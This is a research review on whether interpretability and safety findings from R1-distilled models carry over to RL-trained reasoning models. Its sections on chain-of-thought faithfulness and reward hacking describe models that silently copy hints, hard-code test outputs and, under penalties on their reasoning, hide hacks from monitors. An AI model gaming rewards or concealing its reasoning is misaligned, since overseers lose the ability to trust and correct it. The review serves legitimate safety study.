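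3. They multiplied this difference by the sensitivity of the model's predictions to it, averaged over a series of steps from one version to the other.
4. They kept the 5,000 connections with the highest scores, then removed the weaker ones among them. The remaining heads belong to the circuit.

An attention head counted as emergent if it appeared in the reasoning model's circuit but not in that of the baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The baseline's circuit on AIME 2024 contained 56 heads.

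| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 32 |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

OpenR1-Math-220k is a public set of mathematics problems with reasoning text. Park and colleagues ran the SFT and GRPO themselves, so they could trace a new circuit every 100 steps. Under SFT, new attention heads accumulated, with about half appearing by step 100 and most staying until the end. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret the GRPO pattern as a search in which RL adds heads and keeps those that help, whereas they see SFT and distillation as steadily adding new pathways.

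Like constructive model diffing, this suggests that imitation changes more of the network's internal mechanisms than RL does. But the SFT run's learning rate was 40 times that of the main GRPO run, and a head enters the circuit whenever its connections cross a threshold, so larger updates will add more heads under any training method. Park and colleagues also plotted a GRPO run at 20 times the main run's rate, still half the SFT rate, but they didn't use it to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the method.

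The baseline is another source of difference. It was the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had further training of its own, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B itself. Some of the student's 32 emergent heads may therefore have already been active in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and become less important in the Instruct version.

A more basic problem is that the researchers traced the circuits on different text. The baseline's circuit came from openings such as "To determine", and the reasoning models' from openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that responds to casual first-person writing would count as emergent even if it worked identically in both networks. The published GRPO answers read much more like the baseline's than the SFT answers do, so we would expect fewer emergent heads in the GRPO models for this reason alone. Tracing both networks on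 the same text, as Ward and colleagues did when they extracted their vectors, would remove the problem.

The pattern also weakened in a second model family. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SFT again accumulated heads, but GRPO activated many more after step 500 and spread them over the early and middle layers. They note that this looks closer to SFT, and suggest that a model that is weaker at mathematics has more to learn during RL. If they are right, how much RL reorganizes a network depends on what the network could already do.

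### Do the new heads matter?

To see whether the emergent heads contribute to reasoning, Park and colleagues zeroed the outputs of about five to ten of them and retested the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit.

| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
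| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Baseline heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| Baseline heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Park and colleagues present the 1.5B results as evidence that the emergent heads are needed, but their results don't show that these heads have a special role in reasoning. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the 1.5B model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024 is one problem, and its drop on AIME 2025 is three. On GPQA and AMC, removing the baseline heads lowered its scores more than removing the emergent ones. The 7B model solved four more problems on AIME 2024 without its emergent heads, and it also gained slightly on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

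Removing about ten of the heads that emerged during SFT had a much larger effect, reducing scores on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH almost to zero. However, the scores listed for the intact model are those of the baseline before SFT, so the table appears to show that the original model scores near zero without these heads. If so, the heads were already essential before SFT, and SFT can't have created their function. They may have entered the circuit only because their measured importance rose.

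Park and colleagues got equally puzzling results with heads from an early GRPO checkpoint. They identified the heads after 100 steps of training on GSM8K, then changed their strength in the baseline model. Increasing the heads' output by 30% lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one, and halving it had the same effect. Both changes raised the score on MATH, from 56.0% to 60.2% and 63.0%. If the heads carried out a useful reasoning step, we would expect strengthening and weakening them to have opposite effects.

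Zeroing a head is severe because it also removes the head's average output, which later layers may depend on for something other than reasoning. Replacing the output with its average is gentler because it removes only the part that varies with the input. Park and colleagues tried this in a small pilot on the 1.5B student, and its AMC score fell from about 60% to about 50% whether they did it to emergent heads or baseline heads. They chose zeroing partly because the gentler method didn't separate the two groups. That could mean the gentler method is too weak for this purpose, as they suggest, or that the two groups matter about equally.

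Park and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B also fits poorly with the idea that some heads are dedicated to reasoning. Users can switch this distilled model's thinking on or off, and it scores 80.0% on AIME 2024 with thinking and 30.0% without. Yet they found no heads that were active only with thinking on. Many additional heads became active with thinking off, which they interpret as the network compensating for the missing reasoning. At least in this distilled model, long reasoning seems to depend on selecting among heads that the network also uses for ordinary answers.

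The circuits suggest some overlap between the two kinds of training. Two attention heads, one in the first layer and one in the sixth, are among the examples listed for SFT and both GRPO runs, although Park and colleagues describe the overall overlap as limited. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines why RL preserves existing circuits better than SFT does. It too covers only attention heads, on a narrow set of tasks and in a single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

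## Do safety-related behaviours carry over from distilled models?

Much safety research on reasoning models tests whether they refuse harmful requests and whether a person reading their reasoning could catch bad behaviour. Distilled models are convenient for this research, but there is little evidence that results from them carry over to RL-trained models. In the closest comparison of refusal, a model distilled from R1 differed clearly from an RL-trained model, though safety training may explain the difference. Distilled models also differ widely from one another in how openly they mention outside influences. RL can teach a model to exploit a flawed test without mentioning it, whereas a distilled model would have to learn this habit from its teacher's text.

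### How early the reasoning settles a refusal

A chat model that doesn't reason first has to start its reply with either a refusal or an attempt to help, so its first few words largely determine whether it refuses. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its reply, and any of them could affect the outcome. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Kureha Yamaguchi, Benjamin Etheridge and Andy Arditi studied this in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, of which only GPT-OSS-20B was trained with RL.

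They first checked whether the reasoning affects refusal at all, using 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five public test sets. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and then five answers per chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and detailed compliance. If one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another always leads to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but zero within each chain, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation.

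In all four models, scores varied much less within a chain than over all the answers to a request. GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, partly because it refused most requests whatever its reasoning. Qwen3-8B also refused more readily than R1's students, although it is distilled too. A weak tendency to refuse is therefore not a general result of distillation.

To find which sentences in the reasoning affected compliance, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests whose answer scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within a chain of reasoning. If every answer scores 0 or 1, the first condition means the model complied in roughly a quarter to three-quarters of its answers. They sampled 32 of these requests and used the resampling method from *Thought Anchors*, cutting the reasoning after each sentence and having the model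 continue ten times from each cut.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the continuations agreed very early, often after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B agreement grew gradually during the reasoning.

The researchers then tested opening sentences on their own. For one request, they took five openings with similar meanings from the Llama student's reasoning and had each of R1's two students continue from them 15 times. The table gives the average compliance scores.

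| Opening | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The openings affected both students in much the same way, although opening C led to far more compliance in the Qwen student. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students may have inherited from R1 the association between certain openings and refusal. This is plausible, because the students started from different base models and learned from the same text. But almost any language model might naturally continue these openings in the same way. Testing the openings on a model distilled from a different teacher would help to separate these explanations.

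The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. That model had explicit safety training, which has no documented counterpart in R1's students and could cause the outcome to be settled gradually over many sentences, with or without RL. The researchers also selected requests based on each model's own answers, so the two sets of 32 probably differ, and requests that GPT-OSS-20B answered inconsistently must be unusual. They measured position as a fraction of the chain, so if GPT-OSS-20B's chains were much shorter, a change that looks gradual could take only a few sentences.

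The experiment shows that a finding about when R1-Distill-Llama-8B settles on refusal doesn't hold for every reasoning model, but not that RL causes the difference. Results for R1 itself would show whether the distilled models' sensitivity to the first sentence comes from R1 or arises during distillation.

### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Reading a model's reasoning is a useful safety check only if the reasoning includes what affected the answer. Researchers also call this property faithfulness, although it differs from whether the reasoning produces the answer. They usually test it by planting a hint.

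Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give the example of a question about a culture once known for building temple mounds. Without a hint, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that answer. They count one response as faithful because its reasoning noted that Mississippian seemed to fit best but deferred to the professor. They count another as unfaithful because its reasoning stated that the Hohokam were known for their mounds and never mentioned the professor. They exclude cases in which the hint doesn't change the answer, since there may be no influence to mention.

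R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. The best model without reasoning training did so in 13%. The rate depends heavily on the kind of hint. R1's fell to 25% when the hint was a black square beside the suggested option, and no model scored much above zero when a user challenged its answer by asking if it was sure. Some of the apparent failures are noise, because the tested models switched answers 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason, while the hints made the reasoning models switch 10% to 30% of the time.

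Chua and Evans suggest that preference training makes chat models less open. A reward model that scores the whole response may rate a tidy argument higher than an admission that the chat model deferred to a hint. When they had GPT-4o act as such a reward model, it strongly preferred responses that left the hint out. RLVR, by contrast, rewards only the final answer. By this reasoning, an R1-Distill student might be about as open as R1, since it learned from the same kind of text and never trained against a reward model. But Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with chat models, which doesn't test that prediction.

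Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints moved the models to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Young lists no model as trained by distillation alone, so the results can't show how distilled models compare with RL-trained ones.

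Young concludes that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than size does. The evidence about training method is weak, because Young labels both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring model "RL". Scores also varied between two Olmo models trained with SFT and RL, from 56.9% to 81.0%.

The choice of grader also has a large effect. The overall rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6% with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models. Under the second method, Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and the larger Olmo model falls from third to ninth, although Young describes the rankings as stable. The result also depends on which text the grader reads. In a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

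These differences make it risky to compare a student's result from one study with its teacher's from another. Young found that R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported 39% for R1. Young adapted that paper's six kinds of hint, but attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

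*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of R1's students, by adding hints to graduate-level science questions. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged its influence 54.3% of the time. This lies between the two figures for R1, so the student could acknowledge the influence of hints more often than its teacher, less often or equally often.

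Qwen3-8B scored 89.4% with the same questions and judges. Both models are distilled, yet their scores differ by 35 points. Their teachers, base models and distillation methods all differ, and any of these could contribute to the gap. A gap this large means that a result from one distilled model may not carry over even to another distilled model.

### How much the answer depends on the reasoning

Mentioning a hint is different from using the reasoning to reach an answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured both in three models distilled from R1 and in QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which were trained with SFT and RL. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and the kind of logic in law-school admission tests, they made each model answer immediately, then let it reason and compared the two answers.

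The distilled models changed their answers in 65% of cases, while the RL models did so in 24%, about the same as ordinary chat models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. The reasoning probably mattered if that probability rose from, say, 0.3 to 0.9, and probably had little effect if it was 0.9 throughout. In the distilled models, the probability usually rose, often sharply at the last step. In Qwen3-32B, it was mostly flat except on hard science questions. QwQ-32B fell in between, and its probabilities shifted visibly even when its answer stayed the same.

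When a hint had changed the answer, the models with RL usually favoured the suggested option before they began reasoning, even when their reasoning then acknowledged the hint. In the 7B and 8B students, the probability of the suggested option often grew during the reasoning, although the reasoning never acknowledged the hint. So the students' reasoning could affect the answer without mentioning the hint, an important cause, while the RL models' reasoning could mention the hint but have little effect on the answer.

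Experiments that edit or shorten the chain of thought on questions like these will therefore probably change a student's answer much more often than QwQ-32B's, even though QwQ-32B and the 32B student started from the same base model.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that students rely on reasoning because they learned general procedures from R1's text and had no preference training to reshape it. Their data also support a simpler explanation. The students were much less certain before they began to reason, so their answers had more room to change. Qwen3-32B has a mode that skips thinking, so it has been trained to answer immediately. If a model rarely changes its answer, that may show only that its first answer was already good.

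Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that RL makes individual reasoning steps matter. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and measured step necessity, the percentage of removals that changed the answer. The table compares the labels they gave some of the models with what other sources indicate about how those models were trained.

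| Model | Label in the study | Likely training | Necessity, sentiment | Necessity, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | RL | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| "DeepSeek-R1-32B" | RL-trained | Distillation only | 39.8 | 91.3 |
| "DeepSeek-R1-70B" | RL-trained | Distillation only | 35.6 | 92.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | General-purpose | RL | 37.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | RL | 0.3 | 10.9 |
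| Grok-4 reasoning | Not RL-trained | Undisclosed | 1.4 | 15.7 |

R1 is far larger than 70B, so the 32B and 70B models are almost certainly distilled from it. Young lists GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 as RL-trained. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode and that they classified the model by its behaviour. They then use Grok-4 as evidence that models without RL behave this way, which is circular.

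With the labels corrected, the results no longer support the claim about RL. Models trained with RL appear near both ends of the range, and two distilled models have the highest scores in mathematics. The distilled models' scores fit the finding by Lewis-Lim and colleagues that models distilled from R1 depend heavily on their reasoning. However, Basu and Chakraborty also cite a different Wang and colleagues, who found that distilled models often retrieve an answer from memory and then invent reasoning to justify it. The findings may differ because the studies used different questions, and a model can only retrieve answers it has memorized.

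Step necessity also depends on the model's ability. A strong model can often fill in a missing step, so removing it has no effect even if the model used it the first time. Small models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters averaged 55% step necessity on the mathematics problems, well above most of the large general-purpose models. OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the sentences removed for that model presumably came from the explanation it wrote for the user.

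### Why a reward can favour silent shortcuts

Jia and colleagues built a simple case of reward hacking with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Each arithmetic problem came with a guess from a "Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time, and the model earned a reward for a correct answer.

Suppose the model is right 40% of the time when it calculates, and copies the professor's guess in a fifth of its answers. Its average reward is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.47. Copying earns 0.28 more than that average and calculating earns 0.07 less, so training makes copying more common. A copied answer earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions the professor, so the reward does nothing to preserve such mentions.

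The real model behaved much like this. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score it would get by always copying the hint. It followed wrong hints more and more often, while its reasoning rarely mentioned them. Jia and colleagues also changed the hinted number, either in the prompt or where it appeared in the reasoning. As training went on, changes to the prompt came to affect the answer more than changes to the reasoning did.

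A similar pattern appeared in a programming task, where Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing tests it could see. It often wrote a lookup table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Its success rate approached 100% on the visible tests but stayed at about 32% on hidden tests. The model almost never disclosed the lookup table in its reasoning. A larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, showed similar trends.

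Their last experiment is the most worrying for anyone who monitors reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on ordinary mathematics problems, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. As training progressed, the model mentioned the hint in a smaller share of the answers that followed it. At least in this model, RL made the reasoning less transparent even though the training problems contained no hints to exploit.

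RL doesn't have to have this effect. Jia and colleagues also tried a version in which only the chain-of-thought tokens directly shaped the weight updates. The model still followed wrong hints about as often, but its reasoning included the hint in roughly 90% of those cases, and its accuracy without hints didn't fall.

Other evidence on RL is mixed. Young reports that when Anthropic trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned reward, their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that as RL progressed in models that handle both images and text, a smaller share of responses had correct reasoning that matched the answer. Basu and Chakraborty cite a result by Han and colleagues that RLVR reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy, which fits poorly with their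 own claim that RL produces faithful reasoning. Fu and colleagues, however, found that a model's answers came to depend more on its reasoning during RLVR. The studies define faithfulness differently, and their rewards offered different opportunities for shortcuts, so they don't establish one general effect of RL.

Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make reward hacking harder to detect from that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

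If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. With a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words, the problem would have appeared to be shrinking. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than RL in general, caused the silence in Google's run. The small Qwen model became less open without any such penalty, so the silence probably has more than one cause.

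A distilled student faces neither kind of pressure directly, so its openness is weak evidence that an RL-trained model will be open when it could gain from a shortcut.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during RL. Using this framework to study how reward hacking begins requires access to RL training, but not necessarily a very large model, since Jia and colleagues saw reward hacking in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

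### What students may inherit from their teachers

A student could still acquire a teacher's shortcuts by copying text that contains them. DeepSeek's filter for correct answers would have kept any shortcut that led to a correct answer. If a teacher copied a correct hint and wrote a plausible calculation to justify it, the student would learn from the calculation as though it had produced the answer. The R1-Distill dataset may contain few such cases, because most of its problems presumably came without hints.

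Illegible reasoning is less likely to carry over from R1 to its distilled models, because DeepSeek filtered the samples used to train them for readability. Their readable style therefore isn't good evidence that reasoning stays readable under RL. A model distilled from unfiltered R1-Zero text would be a better test.

A brief search found no direct test of whether students inherit reward gaming, unfaithful reasoning or illegible reasoning from their teachers. The nearest evidence is the experiment with opening sentences, in which two students of R1 responded similarly, but it concerns refusal and doesn't include R1 itself. Zeng and colleagues compared students with their teachers and found similar reasoning behaviour, but they looked at exploration and checking, not at whether the reasoning failed to mention a hint or a shortcut.

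Inherited behaviour also matters for large models such as DeepSeek-V4 that finish their training with on-policy distillation from RL-trained specialists. If a specialist is likely to take a shortcut without mentioning it, training the released model to match that specialist makes it more likely to do the same, because the distillation loss applies to the specialist's tricks as well as its useful skills.

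## How can a researcher test whether a finding carries over?

Suppose a researcher has found a steering vector that makes R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtrack and wants to know whether the finding holds for an RL-trained model. "The finding" could mean the vector itself, the method that produced it, or the claim that one direction influences backtracking. Each of these needs its own test:

- **Moving the artefact:** add the same vector to the other model.
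- **Repeating the procedure:** collect the other model's reasoning and derive a new vector from it.
- **Checking the conclusion:** find out whether the same causal claim holds in the other model, whatever intervention that takes.

### Moving a vector or a probe

The meaning of each number in a steering vector depends on how a particular network uses the corresponding entry of its residual stream. Networks pretrained separately use their entries in unrelated ways, even if they have the same number of them. Models trained from the same base model start with identical weights, so their activations usually stay comparable. It therefore makes most sense to transfer an artefact such as a steering vector between models that share a base.

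The best evidence comes from probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for some property. AUC, a common measure of a probe's quality, is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to models distilled from R1. The test prompts included safe and unsafe requests that used the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Each model has a direction from its average safe prompt to its average unsafe one, and rotation is the angle between the base model's direction and the distilled model's.

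| Base model | Rotation in the student | Base probe on base | Base probe on student | Student's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The probes performed almost as well despite the rotation, but their default thresholds were less reliable. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms for 29% to 42% of prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the students.

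Tsatsos also tried zero-RL models from SimpleRL-Zoo in a preliminary run, but their activations were almost identical to those of their base models, so the run couldn't test whether a probe still works after a substantial change. In a longer RL run, a probe did lose accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that paired names with tasks, added distracting text, then asked for one name's task. A probe trained on the base model to read the correct task fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy over an Olmo 3 model's RL training on code. A probe retrained at each checkpoint ended at 79.2%, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. This was a single run, and some of the files behind it aren't public.

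The position a probe reads from may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that base-model probes transferred to post-trained models with little loss at positions within a given text, but less well where the model forms its answer. Tsatsos's probes read a prompt, whereas a probe for backtracking reads text the model is still writing, so it may not transfer as well.

When a probe trained on one model fails on another, the second model may still contain the information the probe detected in the first. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fine-tuned two chat models with LoRA and found that the AUC of frozen probes fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it.

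Steering vectors can lose more than probes do when moved between models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tests vectors that improve mathematical performance by moving them between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model. In several pairings, the moved vectors produced between 28% and 74% of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors.

To transfer probes, steering vectors or SAEs between unrelated models, a researcher can first learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes. If a matrix $M_{AB}$ converts model A's activations into approximations of B's, a steering vector $v$ becomes $M_{AB}v$. A probe with weights $w$ takes A's activations as input, so using it on B requires the map from B to A, and its weights become $M_{BA}^{\top}w$.

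In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used neutral text to fit learned maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, then used the maps to move probes and steering vectors from one model to another. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The moved steering vectors kept less of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 pairings, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. When a transfer through a learned map fails, the map itself could also be the cause.

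### Repeating the procedure and checking the conclusion

Repeating the procedure avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates, so it works for models of any size or architecture, but it requires new labels. If the original study marked backtracking by counting "wait" and the other model usually writes "let me recheck", an exact repetition will miss most of that model's backtracking.

A successful repetition shows that the method works on both models, but this can be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A direction that is good for reading a property can be poor for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions within each model, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the difference between averages as the best directions for probing were. Conversely, Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector causes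 backtracking in the student but doesn't reliably indicate when it will happen.

To check the conclusion, the researcher first has to state it without mentioning the artefact. For example, "Adding this vector at layer 10 produces more 'Wait'" applies to one network, but it can be restated as "A signal present before the end of a sentence influences whether the next sentence retracts it", which could hold in any reasoning model. The researcher then looks for such a signal in the target model, strengthens and weakens it, and compares the effects with those of random changes of the same size.

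Even then, copying the original settings can produce a false negative. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes steering the full R1 with SAE features. Steering from the first token of the reasoning failed. It worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". With some features, steering too strongly made R1 return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Someone who tried only one starting point and strength could easily conclude that these features had no effect.

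### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains a probe on a distilled model to predict whether the next sentence will backtrack, then tests the probe on problems left out of its training data.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the distilled model | 0.90 |
| Same probe on the RL-trained sibling | 0.62 |
| New probe trained on the RL-trained sibling | 0.88 |

The 0.90 licenses the claim that the distilled model's activations contain information that predicts backtracking. It doesn't show that the model uses this information.

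At 0.62, the old probe is nearly useless as a monitor for the sibling. The sibling does contain the information, as the retrained probe's 0.88 shows. But the retrained probe could be reading something different, such as the difficulty of the problem. Training another probe on the base model, using the same texts, would help to interpret the 0.88. If that probe also reached 0.88, the information would be available without any reasoning training.

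The size of the drop is informative too. Under simple assumptions about how the scores are distributed, Tsatsos converts AUC into a separation between the two classes:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The moved probe's separation is 0.43 and the retrained probe's is 1.66, so the moved probe keeps 26% of what is available. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only cause, it would keep a share equal to $\cos\theta$, which implies a rotation of about 75°. A rotation of 35°, the largest that Tsatsos measured in a student, would have left the AUC at about 0.83. The researcher should therefore suspect something besides rotation. The old probe may, for example, have learned to recognize phrases from R1 that the sibling rarely writes.

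None of the three figures tests a causal claim. Suppose removing the relevant direction reduces backtracking from eight times per answer to three in the distilled model, but only from 4.0 to 3.9 in the sibling, no more than removing a random direction does. Both models would contain information that predicts backtracking, but only the distilled model would have been shown to depend on that direction.

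### A matched design with four versions

These tests can show that a finding fails to carry over, but not whether RL is the reason. Answering that takes four versions of one base model:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Without distillation** | Base model | Zero-RL model |
| **With distillation** | Distilled model | Distilled, then RL |

A researcher can compare four versions of the same model: the base model, one trained with RL, one distilled from a teacher, and one distilled and then trained with RL. A feature that comes from imitation should appear only in the two distilled versions, while one that any reasoning training produces should appear in every version except the base model. The comparison also shows whether RL has a different effect on a model that already imitates a teacher.

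The comparison is fair only if the versions differ in nothing else. All the training should use the same problems, and the researcher should test all four versions on one set of prompts. Several other things need controlling:

- **Token budget.** The limit has to be high enough that few answers from any version are cut off. R1's students usually write longer answers than zero-RL models, so a low limit like the one Venhoff and colleagues used would interrupt them more often.
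- **Prompt template.** To compare activations, the researcher should give every version exactly the same tokens, as Tsatsos did by leaving out the chat format. To compare behaviour, it's worth also testing each version in the format it was trained on.
- **Accuracy.** A model that makes more mistakes has more to retract. One remedy is to compare only correct answers, and another is to choose problems that all versions solve about equally often.
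- **Training seeds.** Two runs of the same recipe can end in different places. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.042, so a gap of 0.05 means little. With five runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.019.

The effect of controlling for accuracy depends on the task. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much less varied a model's answers become after post-training. When they compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a programming test.

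Repeating the training with different seeds takes the most compute, because three runs of each of the three trained versions make nine training runs. Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of steering vectors for each pair of models and kept the best. This allows for random variation in training the vectors, but not in training the models.

### Which public models come closest

No public family meets all these conditions, but several have all four versions.

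| Base model | Zero-RL | SFT on reasoning text | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B |
| Olmo 3 Base 7B | Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B | Olmo 3 Think-SFT 7B | Olmo 3 Think 7B |

The Qwen2.5-Math-7B set is one of three that Matsutani and colleagues used. Different teams trained its members on different problems.

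The Open-Reasoner-Zero set has the largest models, but its last column is a poor match because QwQ-32B didn't start from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. At smaller sizes, the Open-Reasoner-Zero and R1-Distill models that Venhoff and colleagues compared don't share a base model.

Shen and colleagues list the Qwen3-8B-Base models among the published checkpoints they include for reference. In this set, the RL in the last column continues directly from the SFT model. However, the zero-RL model was trained only on mathematics, while the other two were also trained on code.

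Olmo 3 is the most useful of the four for tracing where a behaviour came from, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the training data and a checkpoint from the end of every stage. Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 of the 7B checkpoints with the same sampling settings. They found that the SFT model's final answers lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, while the RL-Zero models' final answers lost 7% on average.

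Olmo 3 has limitations too. The RL-Zero models exist only at 7B. The Think models went through DPO between SFT and RL, so the difference between the last two columns isn't due to RL alone. Researchers can compare the public DPO checkpoint with the final model to see what RL added after DPO, but no version applies RL directly after SFT. The SFT data contains about 2.3 million reasoning texts from QwQ-32B and R1, far more than the number of problems the RL-Zero models trained on. As with MiMo-V2-Flash, the base model had already seen reasoning text during pretraining.

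### Choosing a model to study

Most researchers can't train nine models, so they have to choose from what is available.

| Option | Example | Weights at 2 bytes per parameter | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 GB | Developing methods, studying imitation | No RL of its own |
| Small zero-RL | Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B | 14 GB | Studying what RL does by itself | May differ little from its base |
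| Mid-sized mixed | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 64 GB | Studying a capable model trained with both methods | Effects of SFT and RL are hard to separate |
| Large, with RL | R1 | 1,342 GB | Claims about R1 itself | Few groups can repeat the work |

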